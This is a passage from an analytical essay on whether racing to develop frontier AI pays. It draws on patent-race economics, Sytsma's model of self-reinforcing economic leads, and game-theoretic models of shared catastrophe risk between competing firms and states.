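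In the worked example, suppose the actor discounts the future by 1% a month and the threshold is two years away at the steep pace. The prize term of 500 is worth about 393 today. At a quarter of that pace, the threshold is eight years away and the term is worth about 191. With flattening and slow diffusion, racing is still worthwhile, because its benefit of about 355 exceeds its cost of 300. With flattening and fast diffusion, the benefit falls to about 250 and racing is no longer worthwhile. Flattening can therefore remove the incentive to race for a threshold prize if the prize is modest or the actor is impatient, but this takes much more flattening than removing the incentive to race for gap value.

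If progress permanently stalls below the threshold, nobody wins the prize and q is zero. Doubt about whether the threshold is reachable has a similar effect. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, uncertainty about the capability that superintelligence requires widens the range of conditions in which a state does better by pausing. An actor that races toward a nonexistent threshold spends resources on the attempt and gets only the gap value. Mateusz describes a possible outcome in which both superpowers make steady military progress but neither gains a decisive edge, leaving a standoff like the Cold War.

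Fast diffusion is compatible with a threshold prize only if the copying happens after someone has won. If a rival can copy the leader's work before either reaches the threshold, the leader loses the advantage gained by racing and q falls toward zero. Gan analyzes the extreme case, in which every AI company publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and the companies slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In the same model without that openness, most of the motive to race comes from the contest for a prize. But Gan set the strength of the contest to make the companies race at an assumed speed, so this result describes a scenario and doesn't measure what drives real companies.

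### Why close competitors may race harder

Convergence among leading developers weakens the reason to race if the benefit comes from being far ahead, because there is little gap to profit from. If the benefit is a prize for reaching some threshold first, convergence may strengthen the reason to race, since a small lead changes the odds of winning most when rivals are level.

Suppose the difference between the dates when two developers cross the threshold is uncertain and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months. If they are level, each has a 50% chance of being first, and a six-month lead raises one developer's chance to 69%. Six more months add less than two percentage points for a developer already two years ahead, and about four for a developer two years behind.

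If the prize is worth 10,000, the 19 points that a level competitor gains are worth about 1,900. That exceeds the loss of 1,700 from an added catastrophe risk of 15%, even with flattening and fast diffusion. Roussel and colleagues find a similar danger near parity, where each state's fear that the other will win can outweigh its fear of losing control of the technology. Both then race even though they think a race will probably end in ruin.

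A lead raises the chance of winning more when luck matters less. If luck has a standard deviation of three months, a six-month lead raises the chance of winning from 50% to 98%. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled states racing to adopt a powerful but dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads bring larger chances of victory.

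Economists have studied the effect of parity since the 1980s, mostly through patent races, in which the first firm to make an invention gets the patent. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modeled races in which research is uncertain and rivals respond to each other as the race unfolds. In their main model, both sides try harder as the gap narrows, and the leader tries harder than the follower.

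Their earlier paper, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), gives a reason not to treat that as a general law. It analyzes two players competing for an indivisible prize when effort produces progress predictably. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any effect of competition ends after the first stage. Which player wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient and efficient each is, and how far each starts from the finish. Once these factors settle the outcome, the likely loser has no reason to try, so the likely winner has no reason to hurry.

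The key condition is whether a follower can overtake the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues) models two firms that would both lose money if both kept researching until one succeeded. If the firm that starts first always stays ahead in accumulated experience, it is the first to reach the point where staying in the race is worthwhile. The follower foresees that it will have to quit, so it quits at once, however small the leader's head start. Overtaking becomes possible if research has several stages and a firm can get lucky in one of them, or if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. In these versions, the firms compete vigorously when they are nearly even, and when one gets far enough ahead, the other drops out.

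Frontier AI resembles the patent-race models in which followers can overtake the leader. Sacks took this kind of leapfrogging as evidence against a take-off, and in those models it also keeps followers spending. Leapfrogging may therefore be both a sign that no company is pulling far ahead and a reason for the race to stay intense.

Aghion and colleagues found a separate reason for close rivals to try hard, based on ordinary profits. When two firms sell identical products and compete on price, neither makes a profit if their costs are equal. If one cuts its costs by 20%, its profit equals a fifth of everything customers spend in that market. A second 20% cut adds less, and a follower that merely catches up still makes no profit. The gain from the next step is therefore greatest for firms that are level, and they call this incentive "escape competition".

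The decision rule gives every point of capability gap the same value, v, but by this reasoning the first points should be worth the most. AI companies whose models are interchangeable would have little profit to protect and a strong reason to become slightly better than their competitors.

In the same model, imitation affects economic growth in two ways. It reduces the effort of firms that are level with their rivals, because any lead will be brief, but it also keeps more industries level, which is where firms try hardest. Some imitation almost always speeds up growth, while a great deal of it brings growth toward zero. A moderate speed of diffusion might therefore produce more research effort than either complete secrecy or instant copying.

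Experiments support the effect of parity but not every detail of the theory. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had pairs of participants race toward a target level of knowledge in a laboratory. In each round, both players chose no effort, low effort or high effort. If both made some effort, each gained an extra point from the other's work. Theory predicted that both would choose high effort when they were level, and that the leader would choose low effort and the follower none when they were two or more steps apart.

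Average effort was indeed highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Players invested more after a round in which they had gained from each other's work, which is some evidence that sharing knowledge doesn't always discourage effort, although only players who invested could benefit from it in this game. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2002 experiment by Zizzo that tested the 1987 model more directly and gave it only limited support, since leaders did not invest more than followers.

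These are games with small prizes and clear rules, whereas an AI company doesn't know where the threshold is or exactly how far its rivals have come. The research makes it plausible that close rivals race harder for a prize, but it isn't enough to estimate how much harder AI companies or governments would race.

### The fear of a rival being first

Many advocates of racing care less about what their own side would gain than about what would happen if the other side won. The same rule covers this case as long as P measures how much better winning is than having the rival win. Economists measure incentives the same way. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus what it would earn if it did not. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, say that the outcome of technological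 competition between firms or countries depends on two forces they call the profit incentive and the competitive threat.

In the worked example, the fear of losing is enough by itself to justify racing. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 is what the actor would gain by winning and 6,000 is what it would lose if the rival won. If the actor wants only to stop its rival, a five-point increase in its chance of being first is still worth 300. Even in the case with flattening and fast diffusion, the benefit of 360 exceeds the original cost.

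In its simplest form, however, this calculation assumes that every point of probability the actor gains comes from the rival. Racing can also make it more likely that somebody reaches a threshold that nobody would otherwise reach. If only two of the five points come from the rival and the other three from the chance that nobody wins, the defensive motive is worth 120 instead of 300. The case with flattening and fast diffusion then brings 180, and racing doesn't pay. Whether racing pays can therefore depend on how much of the actor's gain comes from the rival.

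A country can suffer this kind of loss without being conquered. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program of the 1980s. Had it succeeded, it might have greatly reduced the value of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union would have had reason to fear this even if it had no interest in building a missile defense of its own.

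The defensive motive also makes very high risks look acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the rule, this happens when the imagined loss makes P so large that r·C matters little. But the officials would also have to believe that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as the catastrophe, and that racing would make that victory much less likely.

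P also depends on what the loser could buy from the winner. Gilbert and Newbery had argued that an established monopolist will outspend newcomers to get a patent first and keep them out of its market. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that they had implicitly assumed nobody could sell the patent afterward. If firms can trade patents, the firm that develops the technology most efficiently wins the race, and nobody patents merely to keep others out. Similarly, an AI company has less to fear from losing if it could rent a rival's better model. Hostile governments are much less likely to make such deals, so the defensive case for racing is stronger for countries than for companies.

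### Beliefs that are hard to hold together

All eight combinations are logically possible, but some need an extra belief to be plausible.

The belief that returns are flattening fits poorly with the belief that AI capabilities spread slowly to rivals. If extra compute adds little capability, then a country's advantage in chips protects its lead less, as Interconnected argued, and followers still on the steep part of the curve should narrow the gap. If the leader slows down and rivals still stay far behind, something else must be holding them back, such as methods they cannot discover or steal, or a compute shortage that slows them just as much.

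Flattening is also hard to reconcile with the decisive strategic advantage that many advocates of racing have in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such an advantage would require a very large lead, and that diminishing returns make such a lead less likely. Well-funded states can also steal a model's weights at current levels of security, which lets them catch up without repeating the research. In the worked example, flattening reduces a six-month lead from 7.2 points to 1.8. A lead that small could bring domination only if there were a threshold at which a system just above it could do something decisive that a system just below it could not.

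An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, would be such a step. It could not happen if progress kept flattening, but it could follow a few years of flattening. An advocate who expects both has to explain why AI would start to accelerate research at a level of capability it can still reach as progress slows.

People can believe in both fast diffusion and a strong first-mover advantage if they think the winner would collect the prize before anyone copied the system, and that later copying couldn't undo the win. A military first strike or a lasting political settlement would meet these conditions, but better products would do so only if customers stayed after rivals had caught up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions whether an AI lead will last, as is commonly assumed, and whether a head start of even a year or two would justify giving up protective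 oversight. A lasting prize for reaching a threshold first might justify it, but a lead that rivals soon erased would have to produce its benefits quickly.

Fast diffusion also weakens the case for fearing a rival's lead. If Chinese companies can match an American model within months, American companies should be able to match a Chinese one about as quickly, unless copying is easier in one direction. Someone who fears a rival's temporary lead but considers their own worthless needs a reason for treating the two differently. They don't need one if they fear that the rival will cross a threshold first, because catching up afterward would be too late for either side.

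Sacks's position of August 2025 combines steep progress with fast diffusion, so on the illustrative numbers racing is worthwhile only if there is a threshold prize, such as a lasting hold on world markets. If capabilities also had the ceiling that Andreessen described in 2024, the gap between competitors would be narrower and anyone would be less likely to reach a military or scientific threshold, so markets would be almost the only prize left to race for. A country that wanted those markets could win them by selling and adapting existing models, without hurrying to build the next one.

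## Can a lead grow even when rivals can copy it?

The decision rule in the last section assumes that every lead shrinks. If a lead grew instead, even a narrow one could be worth racing for, and fast copying would be less of a reason to hold back. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the policy research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) built an economic model to find out when a lead could grow.

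Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead in AI reinforces itself and rivals cannot restore the balance in time to matter. The concept concerns income, unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which concerns world domination. Sytsma leaves open whether a much richer bloc could turn its wealth into military or political control. The contest he describes begins once AGI exists, and he does not forecast when that will be.

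### Three gaps that feed one another

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which differ in three ways. Technology is how productive each unit of labor is, whether human or AI. Deployment is how much AI labor the economy uses. Hardware is the stock of chips, data centers and energy supply that can run it.

Let x, z and h be the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware. Each is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. The gaps change each year as follows:

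change in x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the technology gap changes because rivals copy, which makes λx negative, and because the bloc that runs more AI learns more from running it, which β represents. A bloc learns only from the AI it can run, so its learning depends on the smaller of z and h.

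The deployment gap widens because better technology is worth using more widely. It narrows as the follower adopts AI and when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. The hardware gap widens because a richer bloc can invest more, and it narrows as the follower builds its own hardware. The income gap, y, equals x + z when hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, and x + h when hardware is scarce.

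| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap erodes (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap erodes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap erodes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much a lead in deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a lead in technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
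| μ | How much a lead in income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |

### When feedback outweighs copying

Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. A technology gap of x supports a deployment gap of x·ρ/|λz|, the point at which the push from better technology balances the follower's catch-up. By learning, that deployment gap in turn supports a technology gap β/|λx| times its own size. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original gap by β·ρ/(λx·λz). The lead grows if the result is more than one, that is, if

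β·ρ > λx·λz

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through money. Better technology raises income, income buys hardware, hardware allows more deployment, and deployment improves the technology. The lead then grows if

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

The μ appears on the right because extra hardware also raises income, which pays for more hardware and slows the erosion of the hardware lead.

Both conditions allow for copying. λx can be negative, which means that the technology constantly leaks to the follower, and whether the conditions hold depends on how strong the loop is relative to the leak. If λx is positive, the technology gap widens even without deployment, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. Slow investment delays the income gap but, when hardware is plentiful, doesn't affect whether it eventually widens.

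Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of invented values, which he calls archetypes. Putting them into the two conditions gives:

| Archetype | Plentiful hardware: β·ρ against λx·λz | Scarce hardware: β·μ against λx·(λh + μ) | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | It disappears |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | It stays bounded because hardware is scarce |
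| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | It grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | It grows |

In the development flywheel, technology, deployment and hardware leads each erode by about a fifth a year, and AI workers are no more productive than people. The lead grows anyway, because β and ρ are both 0.9. This is a very strong effect, since a bloc with twice its rival's deployment would improve its technology by an extra 87% a year before accounting for copying. But with the same rates of erosion and plentiful hardware, β and ρ need only exceed 0.2 for the lead to grow, which corresponds to an extra 15% a year.

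Hardware would soon run short in this archetype. Each year the income gap adds only a tenth of its size to the hardware gap, which is also eroding, so the deployment gap overtakes the hardware gap. Once hardware runs short, the gap grows by about 15% a year instead of about 70%. Because x, z and h are logarithms, that still turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one in four and a half years.

In the stable gap, the lead converges, but very slowly. With scarce hardware, β·μ falls just short of the level at which the lead would grow, so the lead shrinks by about 2% a year, with a half-life of about 32 years. If hardware became plentiful, the same lead would start to grow. A chip shortage therefore helps the follower here, whereas in the flywheel the leader's greater ability to buy scarce chips helps keep it ahead.

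### The scaling wall assumes convergence

Sytsma's scaling-wall archetype shows what happens if a scaling wall makes leads fade quickly. He assumes that a wall would do this, so the archetype isn't evidence that flattening progress brings rivals together. He sets all three rates of erosion to −0.25, so that each lead on its own halves in less than three years, and he makes the feedback weak. The equations contain only the gaps between the blocs and leave out how fast the frontier itself is moving.

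*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers that invest in several skills, such as coding and mathematics, to win comparisons against one another. In the model, diminishing returns close the gaps between developers if, in each period, those that trail in a skill also make up at least a fixed fraction of the gap. This happens, for example, if a developer has more room to improve the further it trails and competition rewards it for improving. Without such a condition, a developer can stay behind because its total investment falls ever further short of the leader's or because its methods remain worse at any scale.

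Data from Raman and colleagues suggest that developers have been catching up. On LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, for every ten points further behind a developer was in a skill, its next release gained 4.8 more points in that skill. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%. Raman and colleagues don't claim that competition caused this, and their data don't isolate diminishing returns as the cause.

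In a blog summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma cautions that closing a capability gap may not close the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which appeared to match American models through efficiency rather than equal computing power. Raman and colleagues do have some evidence on deployment. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers sharing the traffic rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. But OpenRouter's users can switch models easily and are a small part of the market.

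Flattening can rule out a growing lead if it goes so far that running more AI no longer improves anybody's technology. β would then be zero, and neither loop could sustain itself unless income financed hardware faster than hardware leads eroded, which is almost impossible within Sytsma's ranges. But x covers all of a bloc's production methods, not just its AI models, so companies could keep raising it by learning how to reorganize factories and offices around models that had stopped improving. Someone who believes that frontier models are flattening can therefore still expect a lead to grow if they also think that using AI teaches a country a lot and that others learn those lessons slowly.

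### How much of the result comes from the inputs

Sytsma doesn't know most of these parameters, so he drew them at random from the ranges above and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. Between 20% and 24% of the runs converged, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. Between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold income gap. Of the 2,024 runs that reached that gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, which indicates an intelligence explosion, 80 (4%) depended on reinvestment in hardware, and two depended on the deployment loop alone.

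A longer head start made very large gaps more common but hardly affected whether the lead grew. With fast investment, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46% of runs and a two-year head start did so in 62%, while the share of runs that converged stayed near 20%.

These shares depend heavily on the range for λx. A positive λx makes the lead grow regardless of the other inputs, and a uniform draw from −0.30 to 0.50 is positive 62.5% of the time, or in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Nearly four in five of those runs reached a hundredfold gap. In the other 1,500 or so, more than half of the leads faded and only 82, about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap. For a reader who accepts the rest of the model but doubts that AI technology can feed on itself, the chance of such a gap is therefore near 5%, not 50%.

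The top of the range is also shaky. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year and assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year. He then assumes that half of this gain matters for overall technology and that a quarter of that half becomes a lasting lead, which brings the figure to about 0.5. If only a tenth became a lasting lead, the figure would be about 0.2.

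The calculation has a second weakness. It gives the speed at which the technology gap would widen, in logarithmic points a year, but in the model λx multiplies the gap's current size, so the two are equal only if the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A constant addition to that speed belongs with φ, the head-start term, and if copying continues, the resulting gap levels off instead of continuing to grow.

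Sytsma also counts very different outcomes in his simulations as a "decisive economic advantage." He includes every run in which the lead is growing, but the runs that fell short of a hundredfold gap had an average income gap of only 1.3-fold after 20 years. Such a small gap is hard to reconcile with his own definition, in which the follower can no longer restore the balance. The runs that reached a hundredfold gap fit it much better, and they took a median of about ten years to get there with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

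### What faster copying would do to the lead

Sytsma based his range of erosion rates on how quickly ordinary research loses its value, usually estimated at about 15% a year. Even his fastest rate, −0.30, would close only about 26% of a technology gap in the first year.

AI has probably spread faster than that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. It also cites reasoning models, which several laboratories built after OpenAI showed that they worked.

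*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes much faster diffusion. In its model of a leader and a follower, copying closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month, which would remove about 72% of it in a year. The rate is a judgment rather than a measurement, chosen to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the follower trails by six months and would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped.

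At Gan's rate, λx would be about −1.28. With plentiful hardware, the flywheel's lead would still grow, because β·μ is 0.81 and needs to exceed only 0.26. With scarce hardware, β·μ is 0.09, below the 0.13 needed for growth, so the lead would shrink, but by only about 3% a year. Copying closes the technology gap quickly, but the hardware gap shrinks slowly and keeps reopening it.

Gan's equations also allow an outcome between convergence and runaway growth. If the leader advances at a constant speed ν, the follower's own research at speed a, and copying closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month, the gap settles at

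G = (ν − a)/δ

If the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, roughly Gan's figure for a follower at the same capability and date, the gap settles at about eight months of the leader's progress. Doubling the speed of copying halves that gap. The lead can last as long as the leader works faster, but it grows only if the leader keeps accelerating. The dispute therefore depends on whether better AI speeds up its owner's research more than everyone else's.

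Parker Whitfill doubts that a lead must grow. In a short online post, he imagines that OpenAI uses each GPT model to train the next, up to GPT-8. A fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop the earlier models. In Sytsma's terms, a tool that speeds up research would barely raise λx if the follower could rent it.

The argument depends on rivals having access to the leading model. A company could keep its best model for internal use or try to stop it from helping competitors, and Whitfill asks whether anyone has shown that such a ban would work. Keeping the model internal would protect the company's lead better but bring in less revenue, which would weaken the reinvestment loop.

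### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do by taking the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and changing the parameters from the point when the leader's income first reached five times the follower's. One strategy, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and its investment in hardware. Another, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely the leader's AI spreads in other countries.

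In runs without an intelligence explosion, the strongest version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap 93% of the time and the weakest version 30% of the time. These percentages come from only about 80 runs. With an intelligence explosion, even the strongest version succeeded in 12% of runs. Containment did much worse, succeeding in at most 19% of runs without an explosion and under 1% with one.

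In the flywheel archetype with scarce hardware, medium-strength denial cuts the gap's growth from about 15% a year to 6%, and strong denial nearly stops it, because the policy weakens several links of the loop at once. But medium-strength denial lowers λx by only 0.04. If λx is 0.30, it falls to 0.26, and the technology gap still reinforces itself. Denial therefore does poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because Sytsma assumed it would change λx so little.

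He concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, because there is less feedback to overcome when the gap is small. The evidence is strongest for runs with an intelligence explosion. In those runs, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time when it began early, but it lost most of its effect as the follower waited. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. A follower that waits for proof may still wait too long, because while the head start lasts, a lead that is about to grow can look the same as one that is about to fade.

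These tests don't fit American policy well. In them, the follower intervenes against the leader, and denial includes measures such as tight controls on advanced chips. But the United States imposes such controls while it is ahead. A follower could use them only if it controlled something the leader needs.

### The workers and countries that the model leaves out

The model depends on AI that can do every job a person can. Sytsma adds human and AI labor together, so more AI has the same effect as more workers. He assumes one unit of AI does the work of between one and 16 people. The upper figure assumes that AI works all 168 hours of the week, about four times the usual 40, and is four times as efficient as a person. A bloc can therefore turn a lead in deployment into a lead in output without running short of people.

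In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible. When AI does little of the work, only part of a deployment gap reaches income, but the share rises toward 100% as AI does more. This holds if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, is above one. Below one, his formula implies that the share falls as AI labor grows. With an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times as much AI labor as human labor, only about 9% of a further deployment gap would reach output through labor. The work still done by people would limit output in both blocs, so the leader's extra AI would add little.

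The analysis also includes only two blocs. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a related route to dominance, in which AGI makes larger economies grow faster, and shows why other countries matter. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would outgrow it. To pull away, a country or its trading bloc would need more than half of world output. A rise like Britain's in the industrial revolution would take the United States to about 70% of world output, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

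Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most from AGI by selling its services abroad, and the new machines would be built there. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading, which would mean blocking profitable sales by its own companies. Sytsma treats the speed of copying, λx, as a fact about the technology, but in Forethought's account it depends largely on how much profit the leader is willing to give up.

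Sytsma's equations also leave out accidents. He assumes that AI systems able to replace all human labor do what their operators intend and remain under human control, so his results apply only if the blocs avoid a disaster on the way.

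## How does a shared risk of catastrophe change the answer?

The one-actor decision rule held the rival's effort fixed, and Sytsma's model left out accidents. But if a company rushes a dangerous system into use and loses control of it, its rivals may suffer as much as it does. Each side's best choice then depends on what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, can show when racing is still worthwhile.

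### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose sides A and B compete for a prize worth 10. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance, worth 5. If only one races, it can expect 9 and the other 1. Racing by one side or both also creates a risk of catastrophe that lowers each side's expected payoff by 2. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
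| A races | 7, −1 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 3, although both would have gotten 5 if they had paused. A promise to pause doesn't help unless somebody enforces it, because each side gains by breaking it.

Now let the expected cost of catastrophe be 6 instead of 2:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | −5, 3 |
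| A races | 3, −5 | −1, −1 |

This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt. If B pauses, A would rather pause too (5 against 3). If B races, A would rather race (−1 against −5). Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria because neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. The game changes when the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds 4, which is what a side gains from the prize by racing alone.

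*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models choose in strategic games, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Statements by AI company leaders sound more like a trust game than the prisoner's dilemma people often assume. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei agreed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would privately want to race while the others paused. Their answers didn't commit them to anything, though, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

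A laboratory experiment gives some evidence that expectations matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. But players also respond to each other's moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the experiment can't show which game the companies are in.

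### A lead as a safety margin

Formal models of AI races begin with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

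Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ with a safety level of s. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also just below s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The follower therefore does better by overtaking whenever Δ is smaller than e × s, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e. A longer lead lets the leader be more careful, and if the teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

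With two teams, a μ of 1 and the highest enmity, the chance of disaster is two in three. Halving the enmity lowers it to 42%. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the chance is 50% at the highest enmity and zero at half of it. With five teams that also lack this knowledge, it is 80% at the highest enmity. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information about capability made the race more dangerous. The result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, so nobody can slow down, see whether the others follow and speed up again if they don't.

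### When a firm would stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can watch and respond to each other. Each scales up its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm earns more the further it has scaled and less the further its rival has. While either firm is still scaling, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the chance of this in each period is called the hazard rate. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

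Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm should keep scaling as long as the proportional rise in its profit is larger than the hazard rate. If another period of scaling carries a 5% risk of losing all future profits, it is worthwhile if it raises those profits by 8%, but not if it raises them by 3%. The firm's discount rate doesn't matter, because the gain and the risk apply to the same stream of profits.

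In an example within their framework, two firms split a fixed prize each period in proportion to (1 + t)^m, where t is the number of periods each has scaled and m is how strongly the split rewards being ahead. The hazard rate is 0.05. A firm's proportional gain from scaling is m/(1 + t) times its rival's share of the prize, which is half when the firms are level. If they are level and m = 2, the gain is 20% a period after four periods and falls to 5%, equal to the hazard rate, after 19.

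The frontier can advance to nineteen at most. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too, because scaling alone is no longer worthwhile for the rival either. A firm that stops earlier lets its rival pull ahead. The frontier advances at least to the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. Fudenberg and Koh prove that every equilibrium lies between these two points.

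| | Strong reward for being ahead (m = 2) | Weaker reward (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest point at which the frontier stops | 2.3 | 3 |
| Latest point | 19 | 9 |
| Chance of disaster on the way | 11% to 61% | 14% to 36% |

The prize in this example never grows. Two firms that stop together at 19 each hold half of it, as they did at the start, after running a 61% risk of losing everything. The earliest stopping point is slightly later when the reward is weaker, because a firm racing against nobody still has more of the prize left to win. With m = 2, it has 92% of the prize by 2.3, while with m = 1 it has only 80% by 3.

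### Slow news and low trust

So far, each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider delays in this news, using a more dangerous example with a hazard rate of 1. Scaling raises a firm's profit by only 0.5 per period, so both would stop immediately if each could see the other do it. If the news takes more than 15 periods on average, racing until disaster strikes also becomes an equilibrium, because the firm that stops first loses ground to a rival that hasn't yet heard, while the danger continues.

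When news travels faster than that, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. They may still stop too late, since each would rather the other stopped first, but the overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. A more dangerous technology makes restraint easier. With a hazard rate of 1, the firms need news within 15 periods, but with a rate of 0.6 they would need it within seven.

Trust is a separate problem. Suppose each firm suspects that the other is a type that will never stop, whatever the danger. With news arriving after two periods on average, the same example works out as follows:

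- If a firm gives less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, both stopping at once and never stopping are equilibria.
- Above 17%, the chance that two willing firms race forever is limited, and at even odds it is at most 4%.

These thresholds are low because racing in this example is close to suicide. If the risk were smaller, firms would need to trust each other more.

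Better monitoring can even keep the firms from stopping. At 8% trust, they can coordinate on stopping together if news that a rival has stopped takes longer than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If it arrives faster, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods, because a firm can then stop first and expect a quick response. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which concerns teams learning how close a rival is, not learning that a rival has held back.

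*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), deals with models that a company keeps to itself. Each firm in the paper can change speed, stop or restart at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster can strike only while the frontier is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means moving no faster than safety research does.

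Whether the firms pace depends on the hazard. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety moves at half the firms' top speed. With a hazard below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and racing are equilibria, as in the trust game. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At 0.9, a leader that slows down for a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so racing is still the best reply to a rival that races.

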